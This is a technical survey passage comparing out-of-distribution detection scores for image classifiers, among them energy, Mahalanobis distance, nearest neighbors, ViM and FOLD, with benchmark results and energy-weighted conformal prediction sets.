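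Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar mean logits. Their illustration uses CLIP, which compares images with class names, so the cause may be different there. Familiar images did, however, have a higher largest logit and lower other logits. Their score, LogitGap, is the largest logit minus the average of the others, or of the next few. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change this score, just as it doesn't change the softmax.

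At very high temperatures, ranking inputs by their top softmax probability approaches ranking them by LogitGap over all classes. Liang and colleagues state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than the softmax score's at any temperature above 2(K − 1). With 1,000 classes, the theorem covers only temperatures above 1,998. They also say that LogitGap's advantage grows with temperature, but the advantage must disappear in the limit because the two rankings become the same.

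Even a model built to estimate density can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that autoregressive models, which estimate an input's density one piece at a time, can give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones.

Energy does reflect one aspect of familiarity. Akhavan Attar and colleagues found that networks trained on unbalanced data gave lower energy scores to images from rarer classes. This is a drawback for a detector, because an image of a rare disease then looks more like an unfamiliar input, even though the network was trained on that disease.

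Training can also give the level of the logits a meaning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with an additional penalty:

max(0, a − energy(familiar))² + max(0, energy(outlier) − b)²

With a = 23 and b = 5, for example, the loss penalizes familiar images whose energy score is below 23 and outliers whose score is above 5. Adding 4 to every logit now changes the loss. Training with this penalty lowered the average FPR@95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. Both methods need a large collection of unrelated images.

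### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks in 2018, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Setting it up requires one pass over the training images to compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. For a new input, the detector computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

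d² = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The score is this distance with the sign reversed. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features vary little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 within each class and another has 0.5, a deviation of 2 is a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

This distance keeps the quadratic term that the softmax cancels. The difference is easy to see on the ray z = (r, 0) in the classifier with three weight vectors 120° apart. Suppose each class's training features form a cluster at distance 1 from the origin, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction:

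| r | Top probability | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 2.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9998 | 6.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻¹³ | 20.00 | 45 |

On this ray, a detector that accepts distances up to 3 accepts only the points between r = 0.4 and r = 1.6. Farther out, the top probability stays close to 1 and the energy score keeps rising. The point at r = 10 therefore has a higher energy score than any training example, so a minimum score low enough to accept any training example also accepts this point.

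For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the means and the covariance matrix take up about 6.2 million numbers, or 25 megabytes. They describe each class as a single cloud and give all the clouds the same shape. If a class's training images form two separate clusters, its mean lies between them, and an unfamiliar input there wrongly gets a very good score.

The version that combines distances from several layers needs OOD or adversarial examples to set its weights. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, 2025) treat the result as an upper bound on performance when these examples come from the same dataset as the test inputs. Taking the examples from a different dataset is more realistic.

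A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This cancels the contribution of directions in which the features vary as much within classes as they do overall, leaving the directions that distinguish the classes.

### Nearest neighbors and the convex hull

A nearest-neighbor detector makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It stores the feature vector of every training image and scores a new input by the distance from its feature vector to the k-th nearest stored one, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. With k above 1, a single stray training image near an unusual input cannot make that distance small.

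Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes, roughly 400 times as much as the Mahalanobis summary. Every new input also requires a search through these stored features. An image from a known class can look unfamiliar if the class has few or widely scattered training images, because its nearest neighbors are far away.

The standard version first scales every feature vector to length 1. All points on the ray in the last example then become (1, 0), so the distance no longer grows with r. This version detects inputs whose feature vectors point in an unusual direction, but not those whose feature vectors are unusual only in length.

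In *Emergent Linear Separability of Unseen Data Points in High-dimensional Last-Layer Feature Space*, Cha and Lee (2025) measure how easily a hyperplane can separate a new feature vector from the training features. Their score is half the distance from the vector to the convex hull of those features, so it is zero inside the hull. To save time, they use only 300 random training images from the predicted class.

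They started from the observation that a linear classifier could separate house numbers from CIFAR images in the final hidden space with an AUROC above 0.999. That classifier was trained on unfamiliar examples, like the oracle of Li and colleagues. The hull score doesn't need such examples, but it has no information about which direction the unfamiliar images will lie in.

### Combining features and logits

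ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds an imaginary class for unfamiliar inputs. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, it removes the part of the feature vector that lies in those directions and measures the length of the remainder. It multiplies this length by a constant α, chosen so that, on the training images, the product equals the largest logit on average. The product is the imaginary class's logit, v, and the class's softmax probability is the OOD score.

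With logits (12, 4, 4) and α = 2, a remainder of length 3 gives v = 6, and the extra class gets a probability of 0.0025. If the length is 7, v is 14 and the probability is 0.88. ViM therefore flags the second input although its three ordinary logits are the same. Since log(p/(1 − p)) for the extra class equals v minus the energy score, ViM ranks inputs by:

energy − α · (length of the remainder)

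ViM can miss an unfamiliar input whose features vary only in the usual directions. Such an input has no remainder, so ViM reduces to the energy score, which grows far from the data. ViM stores a set of directions and one constant, so it needs far less memory than nearest neighbors.

Other methods change the features before computing the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values. ASH sets most feature values to zero and rescales the rest.

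### The ranking depends on the network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *OpenOOD v1.5*, a common benchmark, because papers had been using different datasets and inconsistent practices, and some researchers had tuned their methods on the test images. It provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test sets. It divides the CIFAR test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by image content, but the ImageNet groups reflect how hard each set proved for detectors. Worse results on ImageNet's near-OOD images are therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped.

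Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found no method that always won. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list the benchmark's results for the main scores. These are the FPR@95 values, averaged over all the unfamiliar sets, with the AUROC in parentheses:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
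| Top probability | 37.2% (0.898) | 57.4% (0.786) | 57.1% (0.816) |
| Largest logit | 48.2% (0.899) | 56.3% (0.801) | 50.1% (0.843) |
| Energy | 48.2% (0.900) | 56.3% (0.802) | 50.5% (0.840) |
| Mahalanobis | 38.1% (0.879) | 76.0% (0.658) | 71.9% (0.667) |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 29.9% (0.914) | 53.7% (0.820) | 50.6% (0.826) |
| Nearest neighbors | 27.5% (0.922) | 56.2% (0.817) | 48.8% (0.826) |
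| ViM | 31.7% (0.919) | 54.7% (0.795) | 43.3% (0.844) |
| ASH | 81.6% (0.774) | 61.4% (0.798) | 37.0% (0.887) |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score's FPR@95 is 11 percentage points higher than the top probability's. Liu and colleagues found it 18 points lower, but they used a different network and partly different test sets. ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10.

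The ImageNet column describes a single ResNet-50. Cha and Lee used the same benchmark with three other networks. Their results are FPR@95 values for near-OOD and far-OOD images:

| Score | DenseNet-201 | WideResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 65.6% / 51.6% | 75.0% / 53.9% | 78.7% / 54.2% |
| Largest logit | 68.4% / 44.1% | 83.8% / 77.3% | 85.7% / 65.5% |
| Energy | 68.9% / 44.8% | 85.7% / 82.4% | 86.5% / 70.3% |
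| Mahalanobis | 87.1% / 56.9% | 69.9% / 26.4% | 71.8% / 33.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 69.3% / 43.8% | 66.3% / 27.4% | 71.4% / 38.7% |
| ViM | 71.6% / 31.9% | 78.7% / 28.1% | 81.3% / 35.8% |

With the DenseNet, the energy score does better than the Mahalanobis score on both groups. With the other two networks, it does much worse than the Mahalanobis score and also worse than the top probability.

The type of network doesn't fully explain this. Park and colleagues also tested a wide residual network on ImageNet and got the opposite order, with an average FPR@95 of 52.2% for energy and 64.4% for the Mahalanobis score. Training is a plausible cause, since label smoothing and similar methods change the size of the logits and the shape of the feature clusters, but neither study isolates its effect.

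The order can also change among the three logit scores. Shijo and colleagues compared them on six ImageNet networks and six sets of unfamiliar images. These are the FPR@95 values for three of the networks:

| Score | ResNet-50d | MobileNetV3 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 77.8% | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| Largest logit | 80.3% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Energy | 86.1% | 64.3% | 48.7% |

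Each of the three scores is the best on one network, and their ranking also depends on the measure. Across all six networks, the largest logit had the lowest average FPR@95 (54.5%, against 58.3% for the top probability), but the top probability had the highest average AUROC, at 0.821.

Since the useful sign varies, Shijo and colleagues choose it separately for each network. Their method sorts the logits, creates artificial outliers from training data and keeps the 10% of ranks that best separate the training data from the outliers. It then adds or subtracts the logit at each of these ranks, depending on which of the two groups has the higher average there. The method's average FPR@95 was 47.8%, compared with 52.4% for ViM, but the AUROCs were almost equal (0.869 and 0.867).

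### What the length of the feature vector contributes

Park and colleagues divided each feature vector z by its length before the last layer and then computed the ordinary top probability. This lowered the FPR@95 from 37.2% to 27.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 40.4% on a 200-class version of ImageNet, about the same as the nearest-neighbor score achieved in both cases. Much of the nearest-neighbor score's benefit in these tests may therefore come from ignoring the length of z, which can be done without storing training features.

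The same change made the energy score perform much worse on the 200-class dataset, raising the FPR@95 from 45.0% to 88.0% and lowering the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.649. This may be partly because dividing by the length makes all the logits small. When the logits are close to zero, the energy score is approximately log K plus the mean logit, which training does not make informative.

Park and colleagues' own method, FOLD, divides z by a power of its length. It then measures how sharply the energy function curves at that point. Because the last layer is linear, this curvature has a simple form:

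Σ_k p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²

FOLD is the spread of the weight vectors, with each vector weighted by its class probability. If all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart, the formula reduces to a constant times 1 − Σ_k p_k², so FOLD ranks inputs by how concentrated their softmax probabilities are.

FOLD's average AUROC over four datasets was 0.872, compared with 0.862 for nearest neighbors, and it takes hardly longer than an ordinary forward pass. Nearest neighbors and the relative Mahalanobis score were much slower to set up and run, while ViM added time mainly during setup. But the best power for FOLD depends on the dataset, from about 0.2 on ImageNet to 1 on CIFAR-10. When Park and colleagues chose the power using only familiar images, FOLD's average AUROC was 0.862, the same as for nearest neighbors.

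### Catching errors or catching unfamiliar inputs

A better OOD score can be worse at catching ordinary mistakes. Consider two familiar images:

| Logits | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 9.9, 0) | 0.525 | 10.64 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 | 6.00 |

The first image has strong features of two classes, and the second has weaker features of one. The energy score ranks the first as more familiar, which may well be right. But if the probabilities are accurate, the prediction for the first image has almost a 50% chance of being wrong, and only the top probability reflects this risk.

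Jaeger and colleagues compared scores by the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. This counts both misclassified familiar images and accepted images of new classes as errors. Here are the results for a ViT trained on CIFAR-100 or, for new subclasses, on its broader categories:

| Test images | Top probability | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
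| Corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| New subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

For the last two rows, the researchers mixed new classes with correctly classified familiar images. The top probability is the best score wherever a correct answer exists, and the other scores are better only on new classes, by small margins. The Mahalanobis score does especially badly on new subclasses. The features of an unfamiliar kind of fish may be far from all the training features even when the network correctly labels it "fish".

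Jaeger and colleagues found that, across their datasets, none of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines over the full range of shifts. They computed the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding did not make the top probability a worse score. The Mahalanobis score clearly helped in some settings, such as with a classifier of house numbers, where it lowered the average error rate from 14.7% to 12.4% when the new classes were digits withheld from training.

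OpenOOD also tests full-spectrum detection, in which the familiar test set includes familiar classes in new styles. A detector loses points if it rejects a blurry photo of a dog as unfamiliar, for example. Zhang and colleagues found this a significant challenge for all current approaches.

Capelli and colleagues tried to handle errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs with one score. Their method clusters the activations in each of several layers and records which classes each cluster usually goes with. It then compares an input's record across layers with the typical record for the predicted class. They report better results than existing methods on two image networks, a VGG16 and a ViT.

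### Prediction sets weighted by energy

Conformal prediction uses confidence in another way. Instead of one class, it returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The procedure needs labeled calibration examples that the network did not train on. One common version, adaptive prediction sets (APS), works as follows:

1. For each calibration example, add up the class probabilities from the largest down to that of the true class.
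2. Find the threshold q that 90% of these sums do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of examples.
3. For a new input, compute the same sum for every class and return the classes whose sum is at most q.

In the cat–dog–horse example, the sums are 0.705 for "cat", 0.965 for "dog" and 1 for "horse". If q is 0.97, the set is "cat" and "dog".

An overconfident softmax can produce a small set for a difficult image. Akhavan Attar and colleagues therefore multiply each sum by a weight G(x), which is close to the energy score when that score is large. They do this for the calibration examples too, which gives a new threshold q_G. The effect is the same as using the original sums with a separate threshold for each input:

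q(x) = q_G / G(x)

Suppose q_G is 9.7 and the three probabilities stay the same. A weight of 12 gives a threshold of 0.81, and the set is only "cat". A weight of 10 gives 0.97, which adds "dog" to the set. A weight of 9 gives 1.08, and since no sum can exceed 1, the set contains every class.

On familiar images, the weighting makes little difference at 90% coverage but a larger one at higher coverage. At 99%, it reduced the average APS set from 25.8 classes to 22.9 on CIFAR-100 and from 39.1 to 32.9 on ImageNet. At 90%, the ImageNet sets grew slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66.

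The effect on unfamiliar images depends on the underlying method. Akhavan Attar and colleagues gave photographs of places to a CIFAR-100 network, with 90% coverage set on familiar images:

| Method | Familiar images | Places | Places, with energy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.2 classes | 6.2 classes | 86.8 classes |
| RAPS | 3.1 classes | 3.7 classes | 5.5 classes |
| SAPS | 2.9 classes | 3.8 classes | 5.6 classes |

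The APS sets probably grow so much because many of these photographs have a threshold above 1 and therefore receive all 100 classes. RAPS and SAPS add a penalty for each lower-ranked class, so their sums can exceed 1 and a higher threshold adds only a few more classes. A set of five or six classes is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar, because difficult familiar images can produce sets of that size too.

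The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee does not require accurate probabilities or a meaningful energy score, although a poor score makes the sets larger or less informative. Coverage is averaged over inputs, so 90% overall could consist of 97% on daytime images and 83% on nighttime ones.

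None of the 100 classes fits a photograph of a place, so no prediction set can contain the correct answer. Akhavan Attar and colleagues therefore judge only the size of the sets in this test. They count a large or empty set as an appropriate response, but the theory does not guarantee one for an unfamiliar input because exchangeability no longer holds.
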